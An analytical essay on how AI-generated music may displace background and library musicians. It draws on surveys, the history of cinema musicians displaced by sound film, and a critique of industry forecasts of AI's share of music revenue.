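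Most machine translation doesn't replace a paid translator, because people use it for text they would almost never have hired someone to translate, such as a menu or a message from a cousin. Colliander reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. If a translator completes 50,000 words a month, that would take 20 million people working full-time.

Literary translation has several of the same features. The publisher chooses the translator, many readers don't notice the name, and most can't compare the book with the original. But the wording is a large part of what the reader is paying for, and a publisher known for bad translations could lose sales. Peng said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. A publisher could still pay someone less to correct a machine's draft, so Peng's claim isn't strong evidence that literary translators are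 safe.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* also scores occupations on their exposure to language models. Interpreters and translators score 0.882, while poets, lyricists and creative writers score 0.875. If technical exposure alone determined the order of displacement, the two groups should lose work at about the same time. But poets have some protection that the scores don't measure, because someone who buys a book of poems usually wants that poet's work, while few people who need a boiler manual translated care who translates it.

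### Comparing the explanations

The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical case, while the last column comes from the studies above.

| Market | Audience's attention | Buyer's saving from AI | Who chooses | Can the buyer check easily? | Attachment to the maker | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Low | None | Editor or business | Yes | Weak | Sales down 28% |
| Fan art on Pixiv | High | None | Viewer | Yes | Mixed | Uploads down 10% |
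| "About us" pages | Low | Large | Business | Yes | Weak | Posts down 59% |
| Manuals and subtitles | High | Large | Business | Often not | Weak | Fewer jobs and lower pay in translation generally |
| Freelance fiction | High | Large | Client | Slowly | Often weak | No significant fall |
| Freelance video | Varies | Large | Client | Yes | Weak | Share of posts up 16% |

The losses best fit the explanation that people care little about who made the work. That is true of stock images, "About us" pages, manuals, subtitles and much fan art. But it can't explain on its own which work declined first, because video editing and ghostwriting held up even though few people know who edited a company's video or ghostwrote an ebook. As with comics, the AI tools of the time couldn't deliver the finished work.

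Freelance video should therefore be a good test over the next few years. If clients stop hiring editors and animators once AI can produce a complete, usable video, the tools' limits were protecting those jobs. If they keep hiring, they must be paying for something else, such as someone who understands what they want and will fix mistakes.

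## What happens to the people who make background work

Musicians who lose background work can sometimes replace it with other work, because few of them do only one kind of job. The loss most directly affects library composers, jingle writers (who write short tunes for adverts) and session players, whom composers hire to perform on a recording, usually for a fixed fee.

Leo Sidran, who told AFP that work had slowed sharply, has a typically mixed career. According to Malay Mail, he is an Oscar-winning composer, producer and performer who also hosts a podcast and supplies clients with original and library music. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* reports a survey of 15,073 members of GEMA and SACEM, the German and French collecting societies. Besides their main role, which for most was composing, 64% performed, 28% worked as producers and 17% taught or coached. Only 12% had no other activity in music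 or the creative industries.

Relatively few of these members wrote much background music. When Goldmedia asked for their main categories of work, 6% named library music, 7% advertising, 20% music for film, television and other audiovisual work, and 42% pop. These groups overlap because members could name several categories.

Background jobs support other music by giving musicians income between albums and tours, and by paying beginners to practise. Someone who writes ten short tracks to a brief has to meet a deadline, work in unfamiliar styles and make the changes a client asks for. Film composers need the same skills, and a director is unlikely to hire someone who has never demonstrated them.

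### Expected harm and recorded losses

Musicians' organisations have mostly asked their members what they expect AI to do. PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music* reports a survey of over 2,600 members of the British society, which MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* dates to September 2025. The southern African society SAMRO surveyed 502 members (SAMRO, 2026). Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reports a study by the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM).

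| Survey | What musicians agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA and SACEM, late 2023 | AI could stop music creators making a living from their work | 71% |
| PRS for Music, September 2025 | AI has the potential to harm their livelihoods | 76% |
| ISM, published January 2026 | Unregulated generative AI threatens their ability to earn a living | 73% |
| SAMRO, April 2026 | AI is a high or extreme threat to creators' livelihoods | 65% |

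A musician who has never lost a job to AI could agree with every statement in the table. The PRS statement may have been especially easy to agree with, because *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) describes it as a question about creators' livelihoods in general.

The GEMA and SACEM survey is the largest, but only 5.2% of members answered it, and those worried about AI were probably more likely to respond. It also included few beginners, since 46% of respondents were 55 or older and only 3% were under 25. Most of the worried members can't have been writing mainly library music, because so few respondents named it. The 71% figure is therefore better evidence of how musicians see AI's future than of what has happened to background composers.

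Reports of actual losses are less common. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* summarises *Brave New World?*, a report by ISM and groups representing authors, actors, illustrators and photographers. Musicians in the report describe income falls of up to 50% as AI replaced paid work. That is the largest fall reported, so the typical loss could be much smaller. The evidence is better for illustrators. Almost half of those surveyed by their trade association said AI had taken work from them, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

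Sidran's suspicion about AI and the accounts of the library composers who answered Monkeyman99 online are testimony from musicians about their own work and that of their peers. One of the library composers, who used to license tracks every week, said that sales had fallen to virtually nothing. Another said that payments per broadcast had been declining for a decade or more, since the arrival of Netflix and streaming. These composers know what they earn, but they can't tell why a client didn't hire them.

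Official statistics show no general collapse in artists' pay, at least up to 2024. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compared American artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect less. Makridis's article *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives composers and music directors an exposure score of about 0.70 and dancers about 0.04. Earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't fall relative to the others. Employment in some of the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but that result varied with the method.

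Hours changed more clearly, with artists in exposed occupations working longer from 2022 to 2024. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023, then fell part of the way back in 2024. Their hourly pay may therefore have fallen over the whole period, even though their annual pay didn't.

These results are only mildly reassuring about background music. The exposure scores measure what language models can do, but Suno is a bigger threat to composers than ChatGPT. Library composers are also a small part of the group, so heavy losses among them might not affect the average. The data end in 2024, when Sidran says the slowdown began.

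Collecting societies' totals have the same problem. PRS for Music collected a record £1.15 billion in 2024, but royalties cover past work and leave out most commission fees. No figures for composers' commissions or fees in 2026 seem to be public. The nearest substitute is Epidemic Sound's spending on new music, which fell by about 3% in 2025.

### What happened to cinema musicians

Recorded sound displaced a large group of working musicians about a century ago, and the U.S. government counted the losses. Silent films usually had live accompaniment, by anyone from a lone pianist to an orchestra. Owners had first tried showing films without music, but the theatre lost too much of its glamour, according to International Musician (1931), the American musicians' union journal. Audiences evidently missed the music even though they came for the picture.

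Warner Bros. introduced its Vitaphone sound system to New York audiences in 1926, and *The Jazz Singer* followed in 1927. By the summer of 1929, about 2,000 American theatres could show sound films, Time reported. Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs the Talkies* puts the cost of the equipment at $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost a large theatre close to $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed the orchestra would recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

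Theatre musicians lost work quickly. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which found that about 20,000 musicians worked in cinemas in 1928 and that 9,885 theatre musicians lost their jobs in two years. In New York City, the number of musicians working in theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

Other sources give larger numbers. The American Federation of Musicians says about 22,000 theatre musicians lost their jobs, more than the Bureau counted in cinemas at the start. The union may have covered a longer period or included other theatres. *Talkie Victims*, a newspaper report from June 1930, ran under the headline "140,000 musicians idle", but that was how many musicians the union represented, most of whom had never worked in a cinema.

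At first, the musicians resisted with some success. Two strikes in St. Louis in 1927 won them seven weeks' full pay without playing a note, because the films already had sound. Some theatres elsewhere agreed to pay orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. But the disputes soon became more bitter. According to *Labor Troubles*, players in Des Moines and Omaha struck in the summer of 1928, asking $90 for sound-film programmes instead of the usual $60. In Seattle, the manager John Danz offered to hire eight musicians and closed the theatre when the players insisted on fifteen. Someone later dynamited three of Danz's theatres. That September, 700 musicians picketed in Chicago.

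The union's president, Joseph Weber, told members that the hardship would be temporary and that cinemas would return to "the human element". In May 1929, the San Francisco branch sued unsuccessfully to stop theatres from using sound equipment unless they also hired musicians. The union then appealed to the public through its Music Defense League, which spent over $500,000 on newspaper adverts, some showing sinister robots, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. Time's *Music* describes one that appeared in about 600 newspapers, in which a robot plucked a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The campaign, which cost about $50 for each musician in the Bureau's count, didn't bring the orchestras back.

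### Where the cinema musicians went

Recorded sound also created work for musicians, but far less than it destroyed. In April 1929, the New York Times argued that the crisis was over, because studios that used to hire two to four musicians now kept two or more orchestras on hand. By June 1930, about 400 musicians were providing the music in New York and Hollywood studios, a number equal to 4% of the jobs in the Bureau's count.

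Songwriters did much better. Studios were making musicals and wanted a theme song for nearly every picture, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 for their first sound film. Cinemas also needed more projectionists, because they now used two licensed operators instead of one and a boy helper. The new operators weren't displaced musicians, whose union had no agreement to move its members into those jobs.

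One 56-year-old musician in the Bureau's case histories was living on savings, had no other trade and hoped for temporary work with a local symphony orchestra. A pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small cinema had taken an examination to become a government translator. Many foreign-born players went back to Europe, where French musicians were already protesting about sound films and resented the extra competition.

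The union adapted more successfully than many of its members. It set minimum pay for recording work and signed its first contract with the film companies in 1938, according to *American Federation of Musicians*. By then, records were replacing radio orchestras, and jukeboxes were competing with live bands. The union fought major battles over recorded music through the 1940s, according to Brooks's (1997) review of James Kraft's history *Stage to Studio*. Nobody seems to have followed the cinema musicians as a group, so we don't know how many left music for good.

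### How much was the Depression to blame?

Sound films spread just before and during the Great Depression, so their effect on musicians' jobs is hard to isolate. *Boom to Bust* calls the coming of sound and Hollywood's fortunes after the 1929 crash "inextricably linked". In July 1931, Britain's Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed, but that no available information showed how far sound films were responsible (Hansard, 1931).

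The timing of the first wave of American dismissals, though, strongly suggests that sound film caused them. Variety (1928) listed 19 theatres in the Loew chain around New York that had dropped their musicians and organists, and reported that most of the players were still out of work. That was almost a year before the 1929 stock market crash. Cinemas weren't short of money either, since by July 1929 they were doing 30% more business than in 1928.

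The Depression probably did more to stop musicians from finding other jobs, because hotels, dance halls and families who paid for piano lessons had less to spend. The pianist who sat the translation exam had been out of work since October 1930, when a small cinema might have cut its staff for either reason.

### How AI differs from recorded sound

A sound film still needed people to write and play its music once, even if thousands of cinemas then used the recording. The union therefore still had some players to bargain for. An AI track needs no new performance, so session players may have no equivalent of that studio work. Their remaining claim is to payment for the recordings that AI companies use as training data, but many players don't own those recordings.

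Small cinemas also switched to sound because audiences wanted talking films. Saving a pianist's $40 a week would have taken four to seven years to cover the cost of the equipment, so the saving alone gave them little reason to switch. AI music behind a cooking video gives viewers no similar new attraction, and library music was already cheap, so displacement could be slower than in the 1920s. But AI needs no expensive equipment, and a buyer can try it on a single track.

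The losses are also harder to see and resist. When a cinema dismissed its orchestra, the Bureau could count the musicians and the union could send pickets. A video producer who generates a track instead of licensing one doesn't have to dismiss anyone, and library composers on several continents have no shared workplace where they could strike.

### Lost side income

If musicians use income from background music to fund work meant for attentive listening, losing that income could reduce how much of this work they make. Suppose a musician spends 60 days a year on library tracks at $200 a day and 100 days on albums that earn almost nothing, and can also teach for $150 a day. If the library halves its commissions, the musician loses $6,000 but gains 30 free days. Replacing the money takes 40 days of teaching, so the time left for albums falls from 100 days to 90.

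If the library halves its fees instead, library work pays less than teaching. The musician would do better to drop it and teach for 80 extra days, leaving 80 days for albums. In both cases, the damage is much smaller to the albums than to the library income. But this depends on finding more students. If there are none, the musician is $6,000 poorer and may need a job outside music.

The GEMA and SACEM survey supports the first part of this argument, since most members do several kinds of work. SAMRO found the same in southern Africa, where 87.5% of respondents were composers, 64.7% performers and 59.1% producers. Neither survey shows how much of a musician's income comes from background work or whether it pays for anything else. One composer in Monkeyman99's discussion thought people with thousands of placements could still live on their royalties if they were frugal, but was no longer optimistic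 about anyone in the first half of their career.

MIDiA Research's *The future of the music creator economy* estimates that the number of musicians worldwide grew by 33% between 2020 and 2025. That doesn't rule out a loss of income, because someone can remain a musician while spending much less time on music.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI takes the simplest paid jobs, fewer people may learn to do the difficult ones. The German film composer Michael Beckmann told Goldmedia that AI already worked very well for television documentaries that need only a musical "carpeting" to set a mood. He said many beginners in poorly paid jobs were already losing them. This is the clearest claim that beginners' work in music has disappeared, but it is one composer's observation from around 2023, with no numbers.

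Producers also expect AI to take over tasks that assistants often do. In a Sound On Sound survey of almost 1,200 music creators, nearly three-fifths saw potential for AI to handle tedious jobs such as vocal tuning, drum editing and file management (Inglis, 2026, *AI & Music Tech In 2026*). Many also thought basic mixing and writing out scores were becoming less necessary skills. An assistant who no longer edits drums may lose the chance to watch an experienced producer work. Over 70% of respondents were professionals with more than ten years' experience, so they had already trained. Sonarworks, which commissioned the survey, sells an AI singing tool.

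The best employment data are suggestive but cover much more than music. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, studied American film and sound recording, publishing and broadcasting from 2018 to 2024. After late 2022, employment in these industries fell while average employment elsewhere rose. Employment of prime-age workers grew where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, though this relationship had been stronger before generative AI. For the youngest and oldest workers, the relationship was weak or negative.

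Palmedo and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI caused any of this. They used payroll data, which miss many freelance composers and session players, and they didn't track individual beginners.

Even if the jobs where people learn their craft are disappearing, the effect on work that audiences pay close attention to would take years to appear. Someone who would have written documentary cues in 2023 might not have scored a major film until the 2030s. The effect would probably be strongest in film and television music, where people work their way up through small jobs, whereas a songwriter can build an audience without ever writing to a client's brief.

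### More competition for other work

Musicians who lose background jobs may look for other music work, which could lower pay for the people already doing it. French musicians complained about this in 1929, when players who had lost cinema jobs in America arrived in a market that was already shrinking.

Some modern evidence comes from fan artists on Pixiv. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators who faced more AI competition began to avoid the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series. They moved towards subjects that other human artists were already drawing. The study doesn't show whether those artists then lost viewers or income.

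In music, the GEMA and SACEM figures give a rough limit on the effect. If every member who named library music moved into film and television, the share of members working in film and television would grow from 20% to at most 26%, a 30% increase. The real increase would be much smaller, because many library composers already write for the screen and not all of them would leave library music. Others could move into teaching or live performance, but there are no good figures on where library composers go. A 33% rise in the number of musicians over five years has probably added more competition so far than library composers changing fields.

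### Cheaper production and new demand

AI can also help musicians make work that people pay close attention to. A songwriter who can't afford a string section might generate one for a demo or the finished record. In Berklee's survey, 74.8% of respondents felt pressure to make video alongside their music, and AI could take over some of that work. In the GEMA and SACEM survey, about half of library and advertising composers had already used AI in 2023, compared with 35% of all members.

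Some of this saving is money that other musicians would have earned, such as the string players the songwriter doesn't hire or the singer Fenix Flexin may not have needed for "Rubberz". If cheaper production leads to many more records that need one or two human performers, some session work could come back. There is no good evidence yet that this is happening on a large scale.

Musicians are divided over whether AI could create new demand for their work. In SAMRO's survey, 51.2% thought AI could create opportunities for music creators, even though most respondents called it a serious threat. MIDiA estimates that the number of music creators, including people who use generative AI, grew by 167% between 2020 and 2025 to 148.7 million. Some of these newcomers may pay for lessons, mixing or a human singer, but they also release music that competes with everyone else's.

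People may also keep choosing human background music. A pianist in Monkeyman99's discussion reviewed their 2025 sales across several music libraries and streaming platforms. Upfront payments had almost stopped, and most of the income came from subscriptions and streaming. But the best-earning tracks were plain acoustic piano pieces, including chilled jazz and meditation music. According to the prediction, calm piano music should be among the first kinds that AI replaces, although one pianist's sales are limited evidence about the market.

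## Forecasts of AI's share of music

The best-known forecast of AI's effect on musicians' income is that 24% of that income will be at risk by 2028. The consultancy PMP Strategy made the forecast in late 2024 for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, which commissioned it to show "the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". Deezer, whose innovation chief was interviewed for the forecast, was still quoting the figure in October 2026.

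PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) also projects that in 2028, AI music will bring in about 20% of the revenue of conventional streaming services and 57% of what businesses pay for music. The 24% loss is about €3.8 billion a year, compared with a future without generative AI. It covers only songwriters and composers, and Complete Music Update points out that performers would also lose income from their recordings.

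### How PMP Strategy made its forecast

The consultants interviewed about 50 people between July and September 2024 and held workshops with CISAC's members. They divided the music market into segments and projected each one's size in 2028 from past growth and market trends. Then they multiplied each segment by the share they expected AI to take:

| Segment | Size in 2028 | Assumed AI share | AI revenue |
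|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional streaming services | €55 billion | 20% | €10 billion |
| Music for businesses | €7.8 billion | 57% | €4.5 billion |
| New AI music services | €1.4 billion | 100% | €1.4 billion |

The market sizes are based on years of sales data, but the AI shares are judgements because very little evidence was available in 2024. PMP Strategy acknowledged that the effect of AI tracks on streaming services had "yet to be quantified".

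The forecast therefore depends heavily on whom the consultants asked. Of the 54 entries in their list of interviews, 24 are for collecting societies, which also helped validate the assumptions. Deezer is the only dedicated music streaming service on the list, though YouTube also took part. The list includes no shop chains, broadcasters or advertising agencies, even though the forecast for businesses is mostly about what such buyers will do. Collecting societies know much about where songwriters' money comes from, but they have no special knowledge of what a supermarket will play in 2028. They also benefit if lawmakers take the threat seriously.

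The streaming figure looks slightly wrong, because 20% of €55 billion is €11 billion. Elsewhere, the study gives AI music 18%, or €10.3 billion, of a €57 billion market that includes the new AI services. The 20% is probably 18% or 19% rounded up.

This €10 billion is what subscribers and advertisers would pay for AI music, and not what songwriters would lose. Songwriters receive only about 8% of streaming revenue, so PMP Strategy puts their streaming loss at about €0.9 billion in 2028. (Confusingly, €10 billion is also its estimate of songwriters' total losses from all sources between 2023 and 2028.)

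The €1.44 billion figure for new AI services depends heavily on a few round numbers. The consultants assumed four services with an average of 60 million users each, a tenth of whom would pay €60 a year. Suno had 12 million users in total when the consultants made the forecast. If only a twentieth of users paid, the figure would be half as large.

### The forecast assumes the prediction

PMP Strategy expects AI music to spread on streaming services mainly through mood playlists, because people use them for "passive" listening. It also expects businesses to use AI for background music to cut costs. The consultants assumed that AI would replace background music first, so their forecast can't count as evidence that it will.

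The study's evidence for the growth of passive listening is that 41% of Spotify's 100 most-followed playlists are mood or functional playlists. That is a share of playlists, not of listening. The category is also very broad, and the study's examples include Beast Mode, a workout playlist that is very different from sleep sounds.

The breadth of the category matters because functional music makes up only about 3% to 4% of audio streams. If it brought in 4% of streaming revenue and AI took all of that, AI would still need a sixth of the revenue from all other music, including pop, rap and rock, to reach 20% overall. If mood playlists of every kind brought in 41% of revenue and AI took 5% of the rest, AI would need about 42% of the mood playlists' revenue to reach the same 20%.

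PMP Strategy gives a single rate for mood music and commercial music combined, so its 20% forecast could mean that AI will have spread far beyond background music by 2028 or that it will have mostly stayed there.

### Losses by type of income

The consultants estimated songwriters' losses by projecting what collecting societies would collect in 2028 without AI, then assuming a percentage loss for each type of income.

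| Type of income | Collections in 2028 without AI | Assumed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | €6.9 billion | 30% |
| TV and radio | €3.5 billion | 22% |
| Live and background | €4.2 billion | 22% |
| CDs and video | €0.4 billion | 21% |

The forecast is built on background listening, yet it has a smaller loss for "live and background" income than for digital income because the category combines concerts with music in shops and restaurants. PMP Strategy assumes that concerts will stay almost entirely human, because audiences associate live music with a musician. The category as a whole loses 22%, so if background music brings in half of its income and the rest loses nothing, background music has to lose 44%. If the rest loses nothing, background music's loss is higher than the digital loss unless it brings in more than 73% of the category's income.

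Streaming services account for only about €0.9 billion of the €2 billion digital loss. The rest comes from social media, video services and games, where music is often in the background.

The forecast 22% loss for background music also implies very fast adoption. It is close to the Belgian society Sabam's estimate of 25% to 28%, which assumes that AI music becomes standard there. The two categories may not match exactly, but a 22% loss worldwide by 2028 would mean that most of the switch to AI music happens within four years of the forecast. A year into that period, only some of Carrefour's Belgian stores had switched to AI music.

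Among people who work on films and television, PMP Strategy expects the largest loss for translators, at 56%, compared with 15% to 20% for directors and screenwriters. It attributes this to machine translation becoming cheaper and closer to human work. That explanation doesn't depend on viewers paying little attention. But the 56% is another assumption, and it adds nothing to the evidence from translators' actual jobs and pay.

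### Two other forecasts

An earlier forecast for the German and French societies GEMA and SACEM is similar. Goldmedia estimated that 27% of music creators' revenue in the two countries, about €950 million, would be at risk in 2028, and a total of €2.7 billion between 2023 and 2028. The report also contains the survey of 15,073 members, but the 27% comes from the societies' internal data and interviews with 16 experts.

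The 24% and 27% forecasts only weakly confirm each other because they share sources. GEMA and SACEM both gave interviews to PMP Strategy, and SACEM has four entries on the firm's interview list. Both forecasting firms also interviewed Aurélien Hérault, a Deezer executive. If people at the collecting societies were too pessimistic in 2023, they could easily have passed that error on to both forecasts.

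Goldman Sachs analysts project that AI will add $3.3 billion to subscription streaming revenue by 2035, a gain of about 10% (Houghton, 2026, *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report*). The money would come from licensed tools for making songs, paid remix features and the recovery of missing royalties.

Goldman Sachs and PMP Strategy could both be right, because Goldman Sachs forecasts what streaming services and major rights holders will earn, while PMP Strategy forecasts what songwriters will lose. A record company could earn a lot from a remix tool in the same year that a library composer runs out of commissions. Goldman Sachs's forecast also depends on AI companies and streaming services paying for licences, whereas PMP Strategy assumed that the rules of 2024 would not change.

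### What happened in 2025

PMP Strategy expected AI music to bring in about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, or €2.15 billion of a €43 billion market. Deezer, which scans incoming tracks for traces of AI, now measures fully AI-generated music at 1–3% of its streams.

AI's share of revenue is much smaller than its share of streams. Deezer pays no royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects, and without them AI's share falls to between 0.16% and 0.49%. Apple doesn't pay for fraudulent streams either. Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reports that Apple withheld payment on as many as 2 billion streams in 2025, though not all of them were of AI music.

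Genuine streams also vary in value. A play by a subscriber in a rich country usually earns more than a play on a free account, and Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams a year excludes many AI tracks from recording royalties. AI's share of royalties is therefore probably somewhat lower than its share of genuine streams. Even if the two were equal, 0.16% to 0.49% of €43 billion would be about €70 million to €210 million, and the forecast for 2025 was 10 to 30 times higher.

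Deezer is small and keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so AI's share could have been larger on other services. But Apple Music said in an open letter of May 2026 that AI music made up "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. Spotify has over 30% of the world streaming market, according to The Ankler. If AI music had earned 0.5% of revenue on all other services, it would have needed about 15% of Spotify's revenue to reach 5% overall. Spotify described engagement with AI music as "minimal" in September 2025. This check does not cover the big Chinese services, but a worldwide share of 5% in 2025 is very unlikely.

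The forecast for 2028 could still come true, but AI's share would have to grow sixfold each year to rise from 0.5% in late 2026 to 18% two years later. The 57% figure for businesses can't be checked in a similar way, because nobody counts how much of the music in videos, adverts and shops comes from AI.

### Songwriters' collections so far

Songwriters' royalties provide a second test. PMP Strategy projected that without AI, collecting societies would take in €12.4 billion for music in 2024 and €13.2 billion in 2025. If AI were already doing serious damage, we would expect the actual totals to be lower than these projections.

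The actual total for 2024 was slightly higher, at €12.59 billion (*Songwriter CMOs collected €12.59 billion in 2024*, Complete Music Update, 2025). The figures in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) imply about €14 billion for 2025. But CISAC counted a large American society, The Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), for the first time that year, and it accounted for about 52% of the growth across all art forms. Without The MLC, the music total was about €13.2 billion, which is what the consultants expected in a world without AI.

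| Type of income | Yearly growth projected without AI, 2024–28 | Actual growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9% | 27.9%, or about 12% without The MLC |
| Live and background | 7% | 7.7% |
| TV and radio | 1% | About −3% |

(The 12% assumes that all of The MLC's money is digital. Schlinger also gives €3.87 billion for live and background income, but a 7.7% rise from the previous year's €3.38 billion would be €3.64 billion.)

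Digital income, which has the largest forecast losses, grew faster than the projection without AI. TV and radio income did worse, but we can't attribute that to AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports* shows that TV and radio income had already fallen by 5.3% in 2023 before rising by 1.2% in 2024, and that it had grown by only 2.3% since 2015.

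Growth in live and background income is also poor evidence about shops, because rising concert fees could hide a fall in fees from background music there. GEMA reported strong results for this category in Germany in 2025, but it credited small concerts, parties and regional events, along with better processing that let it collect fees from roughly 85,000 more events.

These totals rule out a collapse but not a small loss. PMP Strategy's figures imply that AI would cost songwriters about €0.3 billion in streaming income in 2025. That is 2% of all collections, and a rise in subscription prices could easily offset it.

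### A forecast that starts from measured listening

A forecast is easier to check if it uses one measure, because supply, use, revenue and lost work can differ widely. For example, Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that AI played a part in almost 40% of the music released in July 2026. A forecast that used that figure as AI's current share of listening would start at least 80 times too high.

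The example below forecasts the share of genuine streams that will go to fully AI-generated tracks in October 2028. It starts from Deezer's range of 0.16% to 0.49% in October 2026, which is consistent with Apple's figure.

It also has to separate the tracks that listeners choose from the tracks that services choose for them, since different things could change each. Nearly all of Deezer's genuine AI streams should come from the tracks that listeners choose, and that part can grow only if more people want AI songs. The part that services choose is close to zero because of their own rules, and they could change those rules at any time. So:

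> AI share in 2028 = A × g² + d × S

Here *A* is AI's share of genuine streams today, *g* is the factor by which that listening grows each year, *d* is the share of all streams that services pick, and *S* is AI's share of those picks.

The evidence for *g* is limited. Genuine AI listening on Deezer could have stayed flat or as much as tripled between September 2025 and October 2026, so the low case uses 1 and the high case uses 3. There is no good measurement of *d*, so the example assumes 30%. For *S*, the low case assumes that services keep AI music out of their recommendations. The high case assumes that they sign licensing deals and that AI music makes up a tenth of their recommendations, which would be 3% of all streams, or roughly the size of the whole functional category.

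| | Listeners' own AI choices stay at 0.16% | Listeners' own AI choices triple each year from 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Services keep AI out of recommendations | **0.16%** (low case) | 4.4% |
| Services fill a tenth of their picks with AI | 3.2% | **7.4%** (high case) |

The very wide range reflects how little anyone knows. The high case combines the highest starting point with two years of tripling and a complete change of policy, yet it is still less than half of PMP Strategy's 18%. With the same growth in listeners' own choices, AI would have to fill about 45% of the services' picks to reach 18%.

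Streaming services could also change their policies much faster than listeners change their tastes. If listeners' own choices stayed flat, AI's share would barely move for two years, and then a service could multiply it by 20 within weeks by changing its playlists. Policy is currently moving the other way. Spotify has barred AI artists from its recommendations, and The Ankler reports that Apple will require labels and distributors to identify any track with a material part made by generative AI.

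AI's share could exceed the high case, because music generators are improving quickly and assuming two years of tripling may be too cautious. The measure also leaves out songs that people play inside Suno and records like "Rubberz" that may mix AI with a human voice. If those became the main ways people heard AI music, the forecast could be right about streaming services and still miss most of the change.

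The income lost to AI tracks depends on who gets paid as well as on AI's share of streams. If every genuine stream earns the same from a royalty pool of €1,000, AI tracks take €1.60 in the low case and €74 in the high case. If AI companies had to pass 30% of the €74 to the owners of the music they trained on, those owners would receive about €22 and the net loss would be about €52.

Licensing returns some of the money, but it also makes the high case more likely, because a streaming service has less reason to refuse AI music that the big record companies have approved. The €22 would go to whoever owns the training music, so a composer who sold a track outright might get none of it.
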